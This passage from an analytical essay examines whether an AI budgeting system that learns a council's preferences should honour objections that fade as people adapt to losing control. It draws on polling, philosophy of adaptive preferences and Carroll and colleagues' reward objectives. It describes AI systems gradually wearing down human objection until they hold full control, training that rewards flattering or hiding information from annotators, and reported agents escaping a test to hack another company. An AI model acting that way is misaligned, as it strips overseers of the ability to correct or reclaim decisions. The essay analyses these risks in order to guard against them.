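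Concern has also faded and then returned. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. If the council's system had tied its estimate of the power penalty to a measure like this, starting from 10, the estimate would have fallen to about 7.8 and then risen to about 9.8. In the worked example, the system's control share would have risen from 0.20 to 0.26 and then fallen to 0.21, but it could have returned the extra decisions to people only if someone was still able to make them.

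People became more familiar with AI while these views became more negative. Gallup found that 70 per cent of Americans considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64 per cent in 2024. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* describes a similar pattern in surveys by Quinnipiac University. Between 2025 and March 2026, the proportion of people who used AI for research rose from 37 per cent to more than half, and the proportion who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent.

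People also came to think AI more capable. Fewer of Gallup's respondents than in 2023 said it was worse than people at driving or at giving financial or medical advice. If they had objected to AI only because they thought it incompetent, their objection should have weakened. But much of their concern is probably about jobs, and better systems make that worry more reasonable. Gallup found that 79 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025.

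The surveys show that concern has grown since 2021, and since 2023 it has either held steady or dipped and risen again. They are a weaker test of whether people get used to losing control, because the repeated questions are about AI in general, and AI has changed greatly since 2021. People might have got used to the chatbots of 2023 and become just as worried about the agents of 2026, in which case their answers would have stayed the same even though they had adapted.

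More importantly, few respondents have had a decision taken over by an AI system they cannot overrule. They are more like councillors who have heard about the budgeting system than those who have lived under it for ten years. Laurin's work suggests that people adjust once a loss seems certain, and many Americans still seem to think they can influence what happens with AI. People could therefore grow more concerned before a loss and still adjust quickly after it.

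### After the incidents of summer 2026

In the worked example, some of people's objection can return when something goes wrong. Pollsters had a chance to look for this in 2026. That summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over fears that AI might wipe out humanity, and leaders of major AI companies called for slower development.

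Pew's latest survey on concern and excitement ended in June, before these events, but three other pollsters repeated a question afterwards. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, in which 39 per cent thought AI's effect on society was negative, up from 36 per cent in August. The September figure was the highest since the series started in March, but a three-point change could easily be chance in a poll of 1,277 people. The July attack was also already public by August, so the August figure may include some of its effect.

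The other two found no increase. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from March. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that opinion had improved. The share of Americans who viewed AI favourably rose from 42 per cent in September to 46 per cent in the first days of October, while the share who viewed it unfavourably fell from 51 to 45 per cent.

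On these general measures, a summer of serious incidents seems to have had little lasting effect in either direction. One reason may be that people already had other dangers in mind when they thought about AI. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent worried more about autonomous agents. The incidents might also have strengthened feelings about control without changing views of AI as a whole, but this is hard to check because no pollster asked the same question about control before and after them.

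The polls cannot show how quickly objections return after fading, because the public's concern had not clearly faded before the incidents. They also cannot separate the effect of the incidents from that of the resignations, the companies' warnings and the political argument that followed.

Americans express strong feelings when pollsters ask about control itself, though there is no earlier figure for comparison. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll in which eight in ten Americans wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) describes an October poll in which 62 per cent, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. These figures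 would make a useful baseline if pollsters asked the same questions again in a few years.

Some people already sound resigned. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects driverless trucks to threaten his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. A pollster who asks him about AI will learn that he is worried, but he may never raise the objection that a system relying on complaints would need to detect his worry.

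### Approving a step and giving up control for good

The reviewers and developers could usually reverse the steps they approved. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. Someone who approves a reversible step has not agreed to permanently give up the ability to reverse it, and in most cases her approval is very weak evidence of how she would feel if she lost that ability.

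Suppose the power penalty of 10 now represents how much a councillor would mind losing a decision permanently. Approving a step without checking it saves her 0.1 units of trouble, but there is a 0.8 per cent chance that nobody can reverse the step. The expected loss from approving is $0.008 \times 10 = 0.08$, which is less than 0.1, so she approves. She would do the same at any penalty below 12.5, so if her penalty later fell from 10 to 5, her approvals would not change. A system that accounted for this would learn almost nothing about the penalty from her approvals.

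A system with a cruder model, which uses one number for every kind of control, could learn the wrong thing. Suppose it has 1,000 approvals, which it treats as evidence of a penalty of 2, and ten answers to direct questions about permanent loss, which indicate a penalty of 10. If it weights each piece of evidence equally, it estimates a penalty of about 2.1. In the worked example, that would raise its control share from 0.20 to 0.96, although nobody had changed their mind about permanent loss.

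This imbalance in the evidence is realistic. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and they can approve dozens of actions in a session. Pollsters question a few thousand people a few times a year, and rarely about control. So a learner would mostly pick up people's willingness to approve steps and treat it as willingness to give up control, unless designers take care to distinguish the two.

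Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual actions, which suggests that they pay more attention when more depends on their decision. In the October poll, 50 per cent of Americans said that AI was good for them personally, but only 42 per cent said that it was good for society. A system that inferred preferences from how often people used it would mainly pick up their views on whether AI was good for them personally.

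Designers could have the system keep separate estimates of how much people object to single steps, whole plans and permanent transfers of control, similar to having separate penalties for each spending category. The system would have almost no evidence about permanent transfers, so that estimate would stay close to its starting value. Routine approvals would then not weaken the system's restraint, but the system would also be slow to detect if people really did change their minds.

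Separate estimates for reversible and permanent transfers of control would not help if a permanent loss built up from steps that each seemed reversible. For example, a council might renew a budget-writing contract every year until nobody is left who could take over the work. No single renewal would have transferred control permanently, so the system would never use its estimate for permanent transfers. It would have a record of the councillors approving each renewal, but no evidence that they had accepted losing the ability to write their own budgets.

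## Whether a faded objection should still count

Suppose an overseer runs the tests and finds that the councillors have stopped minding. During a trial period they could reliably take decisions back but seldom did, so they are not resigned. The trial has ended, and they again cannot overrule the system. They have learned nothing about the system's budgets that would explain the change. They have got used to the arrangement, or talked themselves into liking it. Exposure to the system accounted for one point of the fall in the power penalty in the earlier breakdown, and the overseer still has to decide whether to add that point back.

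Philosophers have argued about such adjustments since the early 1980s, mostly in cases of poverty, disability or the oppression of women, where people lose far more than a parks budget. That difference is decisive on some of their accounts and irrelevant on others.

### Preferences formed behind a person's back

Elster (1983) supplied the standard term, adaptive preference, in *Sour Grapes*, which is named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In the title chapter, *Sour grapes*, he uses the fable to argue against utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. On their view, nobody loses anything if the fox goes without the grapes, since he thinks them sour. But he thinks so because he is convinced that he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Likewise, if the councillors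 are indifferent to the parks budget because the system controls it, their indifference is a poor reason for the system to go on controlling it.

In a preface to the 2016 edition, Richard Holton separates two objections. The first is that wants give no guidance if they adapt without limit. If the councillors would be equally content after ten years whether the system ran six categories, nine or all ten, then satisfying their wants cannot settle how many it should run. The second is that satisfying an adapted want doesn't seem good enough, because the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he coped without them.

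For Elster, a want that fits a person's options is suspect if a blind causal process, which she doesn't notice, made it fit. He contrasts this with character planning, in which someone deliberately trains herself to want what she can have, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Suppose one councillor realises that brooding over the parks budget will make her miserable for years, so she throws herself into the planning committee until she stops missing the budget. Another comes to believe that budgets have always bored her. Elster would suspect only the second councillor's contentment, although both now give the arrangement the same rating.

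Deliberate planners may be rare. Elster admits in his preface that he was once too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their character. Some states of mind are hard to reach by trying, as when a councillor thinks about the parks budget because she is trying not to.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks Elster never explains why. Elster treats autonomous wants as those that remain after we remove the ones produced by faulty processes, but he doesn't say what makes a process faulty. He also distinguishes adaptation from character planning in several ways that don't coincide. If a process is faulty because it is unconscious, then hunger and tiredness are faulty too, since people rarely set out to want food or sleep.

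Or the fault might be that a want conflicts with the person's higher-order preferences, her preferences about what to prefer, though those can adapt as well. Colburn borrows the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to be obedient. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she also wishes she had no such disobedient wants. Her reluctance seems more her own than her wish to be rid of it.

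Colburn's repair starts by defining autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. A person's decision is her own if she would endorse her values on reflection, and if nothing distorts that reflection so much that the decision stops being hers. Covert influence is one such distortion. He calls an influence covert only if the explanation for a person's commitment would no longer hold once she knew it.

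He illustrates this with a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. Viewers then want ice cream and believe they want it because it is nice. If they learn about the advertisements, they may find another reason to want it or disown the desire as a craving. Either way, the advertisements no longer explain a preference they sincerely hold. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour once he knows he believes it only because they are out of reach.

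On the council, Colburn's test rules out rationalised contentment but allows habituated contentment, provided that the councillor would endorse it on reflection. A councillor who has come to see budget-setting as drudgery could not hold that view if she knew that she held it only because she no longer made the decision. But one who no longer resents the automatic replies can say that she has got used to them, and this remains the explanation once she has acknowledged it. Elster's view of habituation is harder to establish. Habituation happens without her noticing, which counts against it. But she would also have got used to an arrangement that she could leave at any time, so it need not be a response to a lack of options.

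Colburn's test is hard to apply. The overseer could tell the councillor that budgets began to bore her the week the handover became final, and she might reply that she also likes having her evenings free. That may now be her real reason, or she may have talked herself into it, just as she may have talked herself into finding budgets boring. Colburn also acknowledges that his argument depends on caring about autonomy as he defines it.

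### What people are able to do

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge how people are living by their capabilities, the things they have a real opportunity to do or be and have reason to value. They put less weight on where people's wants came from, and they distrust contentment because people can adjust to deprivation. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the result of this adjustment as subjective well-being higher than a person's objective circumstances warrant.

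Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were among the most deprived people there, but only 2.5 per cent of them described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers. An official who distributed medicine according to complaints would have given almost all of it to the men.

Sen also distinguishes fasting from starving: a person who fasts and a person who starves both go hungry, but the one who fasts could eat. A council that could write its own parks budget but leaves the job to the system is like the person who fasts. A council that can't write one has lost something, even if it rates the system just as highly. On this account, the loss remains after the complaints stop, as long as people have reason to value what they lost.

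Sen largely leaves the question of which capabilities people have reason to value to public discussion. Nussbaum lists ten, including the ability to participate effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. This applies to the town's residents at least as much as to its councillors, who hold their powers on the residents' behalf. A resident who wanted a playground repaired could once help to vote out councillors who refused. If the system makes the decision and nobody can overrule it, voting them out achieves nothing. Even if the councillors are happy with this, their happiness does not compensate the resident. However, Nussbaum asks only that everyone reach a threshold level of each capability, and the residents of a town that has lost control of its parks budget but can still cancel the contract may be well above that threshold.

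The philosopher Serene Khader also looks at how well people live, but she objects to describing those who adapt as damaged or deceived. According to a review of her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks the problem with an adaptive preference is that it fails to lead to a flourishing life. She treats oppressed people as agents who choose reasonably from poor options, whereas she thinks Western liberal feminists, including Nussbaum, portray women as victims of their cultures. In *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* (2009), Khader argues that accounts based on autonomy pick out the wrong preferences and give public institutions little practical help. She concludes that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of what is good for people.

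*Adaptive Preferences*, a study of public opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, describes how other theorists disagree over the same question. Some think a woman who accepts abuse must be irrational, lack autonomy or be acting in a way that doesn't fit her identity. Others think accepting it can be a sound response to the alternatives she has.

Under Khader's test, the question is whether losing the parks budget keeps anyone from flourishing at a basic level. It probably doesn't, so the councillors' acceptance would need no correction, even if they had adapted exactly as the fox did. But suppose the system also ran emergency housing and neglected some families, and nobody could overrule it. If those families accepted their treatment, Khader would have reason to question their acceptance, even if they had reached it through open and fully informed reasoning. Colburn's test could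 give the opposite verdict in both cases.

Khader's account suggests another way to read the ratings. A councillor may rate the arrangement highly because it is the best on offer, while still preferring one that nobody has proposed. Her rating would then be sincere, and her preferences might not have changed.

It is hard to decide what flourishing includes. Hunger and violence damage almost any life, but people disagree about whether self-government is part of basic flourishing. If it is, the council has lost something serious, and otherwise it has lost little more than some administrative work.

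### In defence of adapted preferences

Several philosophers think this suspicion of adapted preferences has gone too far. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many preferences others dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A runner whose knee gives out might take up swimming and come to prefer it. It would be odd to insist that this preference doesn't count because she would never have developed it with a good knee.

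Bruckner judges a preference by how the person herself appraises it. If a councillor thinks about her indifference to the parks budget, remembers that she once minded and is glad to have moved on, Bruckner would respect her current preference. He would have less reason to respect it if she had never considered the matter, or if on reflection she was sorry to have lost interest.

But her reflection may have adapted too. Friedman's obedient wife would approve of her own obedience. After ten years, the councillors may judge budgets by punctuality and cost, because the system reports those figures each quarter. If they no longer ask whether the town had a say, reflecting won't prompt them to ask it. The overseer could ask them to consider how they came to hold their view as well as the view itself. That would help a councillor who had forgotten the history, but not one who remembers it and sees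 nothing wrong with it.

But an overseer can take this doubt too far. An overseer might discount a councillor's preference, then the councillor's approval of that preference, and then the councillor's approval after learning how the preference formed. In that case, nothing the councillor says could change the overseer's mind.

Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, raises a concern of this kind about disabled people. Many report that their lives go well, but people who assume that disability must make a life worse attribute these reports to adaptation. This reasoning can become circular, because the only sign that a report is distorted may be that it conflicts with what the listener already believed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being*, the assumption that disabled people are badly off has contributed to disabled infants being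 denied life-saving treatment and to some health planners assigning a lower value to disabled lives.

Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that neither of the usual accounts of adaptive preferences, which define them by a lack of autonomy or by harm to well-being, supports such blanket dismissal. An overseer who assumes that every contented councillor has adapted likewise makes the mistake that Barnes describes. The overseer needs evidence about these councillors, such as the results of planted errors and audits.

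A critic can accept much of this, and believe people who say they are content, but still doubt what they say about whether anything was lost. A councillor knows better than anyone whether she is content, but she is a weaker authority on whether the town lost anything when it gave up the parks budget, especially if she never set a budget herself.

*Disability, rationality, and justice* offers a related reply by distinguishing preferences that are unreliable guides to a person's well-being from those that are unreliable guides to what justice requires. The chapter classes both kinds as non-autonomous, but only the first as irrational. So we can deny that a person's preference shows what she is owed without questioning her ability to reason. A councillor might be right that she is happier without the parks budget, but this doesn't settle whether residents are owed an elected body that can overrule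 the system.

The two cases also differ in who is affected by the doubt. When doctors discount disabled people's reports, disabled people may lose treatment. When an overseer discounts the councillors' contentment, she mainly limits the system, so her doubts are less dangerous, though she may still be wrong.

Dale Dorsey goes further than Bruckner or Barnes. In 2017 he argued that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive, though he takes no position on whether they are problematic. One way to see his point is to compare a councillor who stopped caring about the parks budget after losing it with one who never cared. If indifference is a bad guide to the budget's value, it is equally bad in both, even though only the first councillor has adapted.

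The councillors who objected in the first year had already set budgets for years, and having that control may have taught them to value it, as living under democracy seems to make people value democracy. If adaptation to circumstances discredits their later contentment, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also discredit their earlier objection.

The best answer to Dorsey is that adaptation changes what contentment can tell us. Suppose that after one year a council is content with probability 0.7 if the system serves it well, and 0.1 if the system serves it badly. An overseer who thinks both equally likely, and then finds the council content, should put the chance that the system serves it well at

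$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.1} = 0.875$$

After ten years, most councils have adjusted. Suppose the probability of contentment is now 0.9 with good service and 0.8 with bad service. The same finding should raise her estimate only from 0.5 to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.8} \approx 0.53$$

The councillors may be happier than they were after one year, but their happiness is much weaker evidence about the system. This is a milder version of Holton's point about wants that adapt without limit.

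Dorsey could accept this calculation, since its criticism applies only to what others infer from the preference. The calculation also assumes that an arrangement can be good or bad for people whether or not they now want it. Someone who thinks that a life goes well exactly to the extent that it satisfies the person's present wants would reject that assumption. On that view, a council that is content with an arrangement is well served by it, and there is nothing further to infer.

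### The charge of paternalism

The councillors could fairly ask what entitles the overseer to decide which of their preferences count. They are adults who hold elected office and have lived with the arrangement for ten years. Someone who tells them they would want the parks budget back if they saw things clearly is claiming to know their interests better than they do.

How serious this charge is depends on what the overseer does next. If she restores the councillors' power to overrule the system, those who are content can ignore that power, and nobody has forced them to do anything. If she makes them write the parks budget themselves, she replaces their judgement with her own. She also overrules them if they vote to hand over the emergency reserve and she blocks the vote because she thinks their preference is adaptive, even though she aims to preserve their control. She can therefore give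 an old objection some weight without holding people to it.

Keeping an option open also costs money. The council can't take back the parks budget unless somebody knows how to write one, so it has to employ and train people for work they may never have to do. Residents who would rather spend that money on the library could complain that the overseer is imposing her view of self-government on them. The justice argument gives her some defence. She can keep an elected body able to overrule the system for the sake of residents who still mind, or who may mind later, without claiming that the councillors are mistaken about their own good.

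The charge is more serious if the system decides which preferences are adaptive. It could then discount the councillors' contentment and restrain itself, but it could just as easily dismiss their first-year complaints as passing reactance. Deciding whose views count is also a considerable power. If nobody can challenge the system's diagnosis, the council has lost control of that decision, which matters more than control of the parks.

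### Whether people can free themselves by wanting less

So far the dispute has been about how much an adapted preference should count. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument is about whether freedom depends on preferences at all.

Suppose that being free means that nothing prevents you from doing what you want. A prisoner who longs to leave her cell is then unfree, but she can free herself by ceasing to want to leave. A tyrant could likewise liberate his subjects by training them to want only what he allows. Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, rejects any definition with this result. He grants that giving up desires may bring serenity or strength, but he doesn't think it makes a person freer. A person's freedom must therefore depend on which options (Berlin compared them to doors) are open to her, including those she doesn't want.

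Spisiak's (2023) dissertation traces Berlin's search for a concept of liberty that was less contradictory and less open to perversion. Spisiak finds that this search was rooted in a resolve to treat people as individuals capable of choice. That explains why Berlin didn't rely on people's actual desires, since a capacity for choice includes the capacity to want something different later.

In the first year, the councillors resented being unable to overrule the parks budget. By the tenth, they still can't overrule it but no longer care. By this argument, they are no freer in this respect than they were, and even a perfectly accurate estimate of their preferences would not show that.

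Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, extended Berlin's argument in 2011. In his example, a door is open, but a door-keeper could shut it whenever he liked and leaves it open because he is fond of you. If an open door is enough for freedom, you could make yourself free by flattering him. Pettit finds this as absurd as freeing yourself by wanting less. Berlin's argument shows that your freedom can't depend on your own preferences. Pettit concludes that it can't depend on the door-keeper's either, so you are free only if nobody can shut the door at will.

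This changes the verdict on the four categories that the council kept. The system leaves the emergency reserve to the councillors because it estimates that they would mind losing it, and it could take the reserve if that estimate changed. On Berlin's view the council is free with respect to the reserve but not the parks. On Pettit's view it is unfree with respect to both, and already was in the first year, when the power penalty was highest. The system's learned restraint is like the door-keeper's fondness, because either could change. Councillors who complain loudly to keep the estimate high are doing much the same as someone who flatters the door-keeper to stay in his favour.

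One objection to Berlin is that not every lost option matters, and it is hard to say which do without mentioning what people want. Councillors who gained the right to choose the font of the parks report would have one more option but hardly any more freedom. Sen argued that the extent of a person's freedom depends on the value of her options as well as their number. But if we measure that value by her present preferences, losing an option would reduce her freedom less once she had stopped wanting it, which is the problem Berlin raised. It would be safer to ask what she might reasonably come to want, or what others in her position value. Both measures still rely on preferences, but they depend less on what she has got used to.

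Pettit faces a different objection from Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who think that freedom requires only the absence of interference. They reply that flattering the door-keeper does let you go through the door, which you could not do before. You still can't both go through it and treat him as you please, so you have fewer combinations of actions open to you than someone with no door-keeper. On their view, the more likely the door-keeper is to shut the door, the more your dependence on him reduces your freedom. A council facing a system with a stable penalty of 10 would then be freer with respect to the reserve than one facing a system whose penalty is falling towards 2, whereas for Pettit neither is free.

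Critics also argue that Pettit's condition is impossible to meet, because someone can always interfere if enough others help, and a national government could abolish the council. Pettit answers that power over people need not make them unfree if they can control how its holder uses it. By that standard, the system could keep writing budgets as long as the councillors had an override it could not remove. They would not need to use the override, or even want it.

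Berlin's argument shows that a loss of freedom can outlast the complaint about it, but doesn't show how much the loss matters. The council may have gained ten years of better parks and many free evenings, and people reasonably give up some freedom for such things. The weakness of the objection in the tenth year is one reason to think the exchange was worthwhile, but not a reason to think the council lost no freedom.

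### Three contented councillors

Nearly all these philosophers agree that a lack of complaints doesn't settle whether an objection still counts. Even Bruckner would want to know what the councillors think on reflection. All of them could agree that a resigned councillor's objection still counts, because she still has it. They disagree most about people who really are content.

Suppose three councillors give the arrangement equally good ratings. Ana once ran the parks budget and has talked herself into believing the work was tedious. Ben once ran the libraries budget and has got used to not running it. Carol joined the council in the eighth year and has never set a budget.

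Elster would suspect Ana's contentment. He would also suspect Carol's if she thinks little of budgets only because councillors have none to set, since his test covers preferences formed under a restriction as well as those that change. Colburn would discount Ana's contentment until she had a reason for it that still held once she knew where her contentment came from. He could accept Ben's. He could probably accept Carol's too, because she can say that budgets were never part of her job, and that reason would still hold. Bruckner could accept all three people's attitudes if they approved of them on reflection.

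The differences between Ana, Ben and Carol hardly matter to Sen, Nussbaum, Khader, Berlin and Pettit, who ask what the council can do, how well people live as a result, or who could stop them. But these writers sometimes disagree. If the council regained its override but nobody remembered how to write a budget, Berlin would count it as free to write one, because he distinguishes being unable to do something from being prevented by others. Sen would say that the council still lacked the capability, since a right that nobody can use is not a real opportunity.

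The more people have adapted, the more it matters whether a faded objection still counts. In the earlier breakdown, adding back the point lost to exposure raises the power penalty from 8 to 9 and lowers the control share from 0.25 to 0.22. But if exposure alone had lowered the penalty from 10 to 2, restoring the lost objection would lower the share from 1.00 to 0.20. Even the higher penalty would not fully represent the views of Sen, Berlin or Pettit, because they don't judge the council's loss only by how much it minded.

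The difference also grows with time. At each election a few more people like Ana and Ben leave, and people like Carol replace them. Eventually nobody on the council has ever objected. The council still can't overrule the parks budget, but there may be nothing wrong according to the accounts that judge preferences by how they changed.

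## Which preferences the system should follow

The budgeting system needs a set of preferences to score its plans, so its designer has to choose one before philosophers agree about Ana, Ben and Carol. The system could use the councillors' present preferences, the ones they held in the first year, or the ones they would have developed without the system. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives of this kind and conclude that each either tends to produce influence that people would not want or is so cautious that the system may do very little.

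### Eight objectives in the worked example

In the worked example, a control share of $c$ scores $2c - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda c^2$ per period. The power penalty $\lambda$ starts at 10, and each period multiplies it by $1 - 0.5c$. The table shows the share a system would take under each objective if people's objection never recovered.

| Objective | Whose preferences score the plan | Control share |
|---|---|---|
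| Myopic reward | People's present ones, one period at a time | 0.20, rising to 1.00 in period 9 |
| Real-time reward | People's at each moment, added up over the run | 0.66, 0.80, then almost everything |
| Final reward | People's at the end of the run | 1.00 from the start |
| Initial reward | People's at the start | 0.20 throughout |
| Natural shifts reward | Those people would have had without the system | 0.20, unless the objection fades anyway |
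| Constrained real-time reward | People's at each moment, with no influence allowed | 0 |
| Privileged reward | One chosen standard, $\lambda^*$ | $2/\lambda^*$, up to 1.00 |
| ParetoUD | All those people could come to have | A constant share from 0.20 to 0.40 |

Objectives that rely on people's present or later preferences all end in full control. Myopic reward is the short-sighted system described earlier, and real-time reward adds the foresight that makes early control worthwhile. Final reward favors early control even more because it ignores early objections. In a nine-period run, a system that takes full control at once halves the penalty every period, so the penalty ends at 0.02. People with that final penalty would score the nine periods at a total of 17.9 out of 18, although people at the time would have scored the first period at −3.

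The case for final reward is that people judge better in hindsight, which is true when they have learned something. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between final reward and how developers train language models on human feedback. Annotators compare responses after reading them, so training can reward a model for flattering the annotators or hiding information from them.

Under initial reward, the system keeps its share at 0.20 however much the councillors adapt. But living with that share still changes them. It lowers the penalty by a tenth each period, and the penalty drops below 2 in the seventeenth. From then on, the councillors would hand over everything if the system asked, but it continues to take 0.20.

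Freezing people's first-year fear usefully protects them if they have merely got used to the system, but it is a waste if they have good reason to trust it. The fear may have been mistaken from the start, for example if they expected the system to close the libraries and it never did. If the right penalty is 1, full control is worth 1.5 per period and a share of 0.20 is worth 0.38, so freezing the mistaken fear loses 1.12 per period.

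The opposite mistake causes a larger loss. If the right penalty is still 10, full control scores −3 and a share of 0.20 scores 0.2, a difference of 3.2 per period. A system that had to choose between those two shares should stay at 0.20 unless it was more than 74 per cent sure that the lower penalty was right. It could also choose a share in between. If the two penalties are equally likely, the expected penalty is 5.5 and the best share is 0.36. Another reason for caution is that a council that has kept control can hand it over later, but may be unable to recover control it has lost.

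Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid this freezing by following the preferences people would have developed without the system. In the example, the penalty would have stayed at 10, so the share stays at 0.20. If news of good results elsewhere had lowered the penalty to 8, the share would rise to 0.25. But even without this system, other AI systems may still change people's preferences. Suppose that schools, hospitals and neighbouring councils all hand decisions to AI, and that this lowers the councillors' penalty by a tenth each period whatever their own system does. Their system would then reach full control in the seventeenth period. If all those systems used the same objective, each would count the fading that the others caused as natural. Together they could weaken an objection and then act on the change, although none of them could have done so if it had caused the change alone.

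Constrained real-time reward forbids the system to influence people's preferences at all. Taking any share of control lowers the penalty, so the system must take none. (In a run of fixed length, it could take some control in the last period, when the effect would come too late to count.) The constraint rules out even welcome influence, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples the system can only do nothing.

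With privileged reward, someone decides which penalty is right, and the system keeps to that standard. A standard of 10 gives a share of 0.20, a standard of 4 gives 0.50, and a standard of 2 gives full control. Carroll and colleagues include in this group Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (roughly, what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer) and proposals to correct for people's cognitive biases. The chosen standard doesn't stop people's own preferences from changing either. With a standard of 4, the councillors' actual penalty falls to 3.2 by the fifth period and keeps falling. The system ignores that fall, which is the advantage of a fixed standard, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether 4 was the right number.

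### At least as good as inaction

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid choosing between people's earlier and later preferences. It has two parts. A policy $\pi$ is "unambiguously desirable" if people in every condition $\theta$ that they could reach would rate it at least as highly as the policy of doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

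Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total score that people in condition $\theta$ would give the whole run. In the example, doing nothing scores 0, and people with a penalty of 10 are the hardest to satisfy. They accept a constant share $c$ if $2c - 5c^2 \geq 0$, so $c$ can be at most 0.40.

The other part is Pareto efficiency, which rejects a policy if another acceptable policy would be better from one point of view and no worse from any. That rules out constant shares below 0.20, because everyone would prefer 0.20. Between 0.20 and 0.40, a higher share suits people who mind less and a lower share suits people who mind more, so ParetoUD permits any share in that range. At 0.40, people with the original penalty gain nothing from having the system, and only the people they may become benefit.

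Efficiency also closes a loophole in the desirability test. A system could take full control in one period and 0.20 in fifteen others, and people with a penalty of 10 would score the whole run at exactly 0, which passes the test. Efficiency rules this out because a constant 0.25 gives the system the same total control and everyone prefers it.

The limit stays at 0.40 as people adapt, because people with a penalty of 10 remain on the list of those the policy must satisfy. This protection would disappear if the system drew up a new list each period from people's current condition. Nobody in the example regains a lost objection, so the limit would become $4/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the current penalty. A system that always went up to the limit would take 0.40, 0.50 and 0.67 in the first three periods and full control in the fourth, five periods sooner than the short-sighted system. Re-inference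 can therefore remove the protection that even a cautious objective provides, if it also updates whose preferences count.

ParetoUD's results depend heavily on the most hostile condition that people could reach. If reactance could raise the penalty to 20, the limit would fall to 0.20. If a councillor could come to dislike losing the first decision as much as losing any other, with a penalty of $10c$, only a share of zero would pass. *Constructive Alignment* objects that doing nothing always passes the test and that ParetoUD would probably recommend it in many real cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that the objective is conservative. They suggest that developers should reconsider whether to build the system if no action would be an improvement from every point of view.

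### Why earlier wishes might bind later selves

Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, a woman with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. Refusing would override her current request, but obeying would defeat the purpose of her earlier instruction, which she gave because she expected to change her mind.

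The philosopher Derek Parfit discusses a more serious case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals with age, so he commits to this in a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older man cannot release her from it.

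Two points in the young man's favour also apply to the council. He foresaw the change and rejected it in advance, so his later request is exactly what he asked her to resist. Other people also depend on his promise. If councillors in their first year insist that elected members must keep the emergency reserve, they do so partly for residents, who will still have a stake in the matter after the councillors stop caring about it.

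But the older man has to live with the result, and he may have learned something about farming or peasants in the meantime. Following an early wish can also make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt another of Parfit's examples, in which Derek most wants to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He would hate being one. An assistant that followed his initial preferences would talk him into becoming a poet and keep him at it for life.

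Parfit also points out that some desires are conditional on our still having them later. Someone who wants to swim this afternoon usually wants to only if she still feels like it then. Other desires have no such condition. A councillor might want to keep the parks budget for as long as she enjoys the work, or she might want the council to keep it whether or not she still cares. Only the second wish gives the system a reason to hold back after she has stopped caring. The overseer could ask her in the first year which wish she has.

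Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), suggests a compromise in which a person decides by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. In the worked example, suppose the system gives a weight of $w$ to the original penalty and the rest to the current one:

$$\lambda_{\text{used}} = 10w + (1 - w)\lambda_t$$

If both count equally, the penalty it uses never falls below 5, and its share never exceeds 0.40. Giving the original councillors a weight $w$ of at least a fifth permanently prevents full control, since $10w$ is then at least 2. But a past self should arguably count for less as the person grows less like her. If $w$ starts at a half and shrinks by 5 per cent a year, it drops below a fifth after 18 years, and full control becomes possible again.

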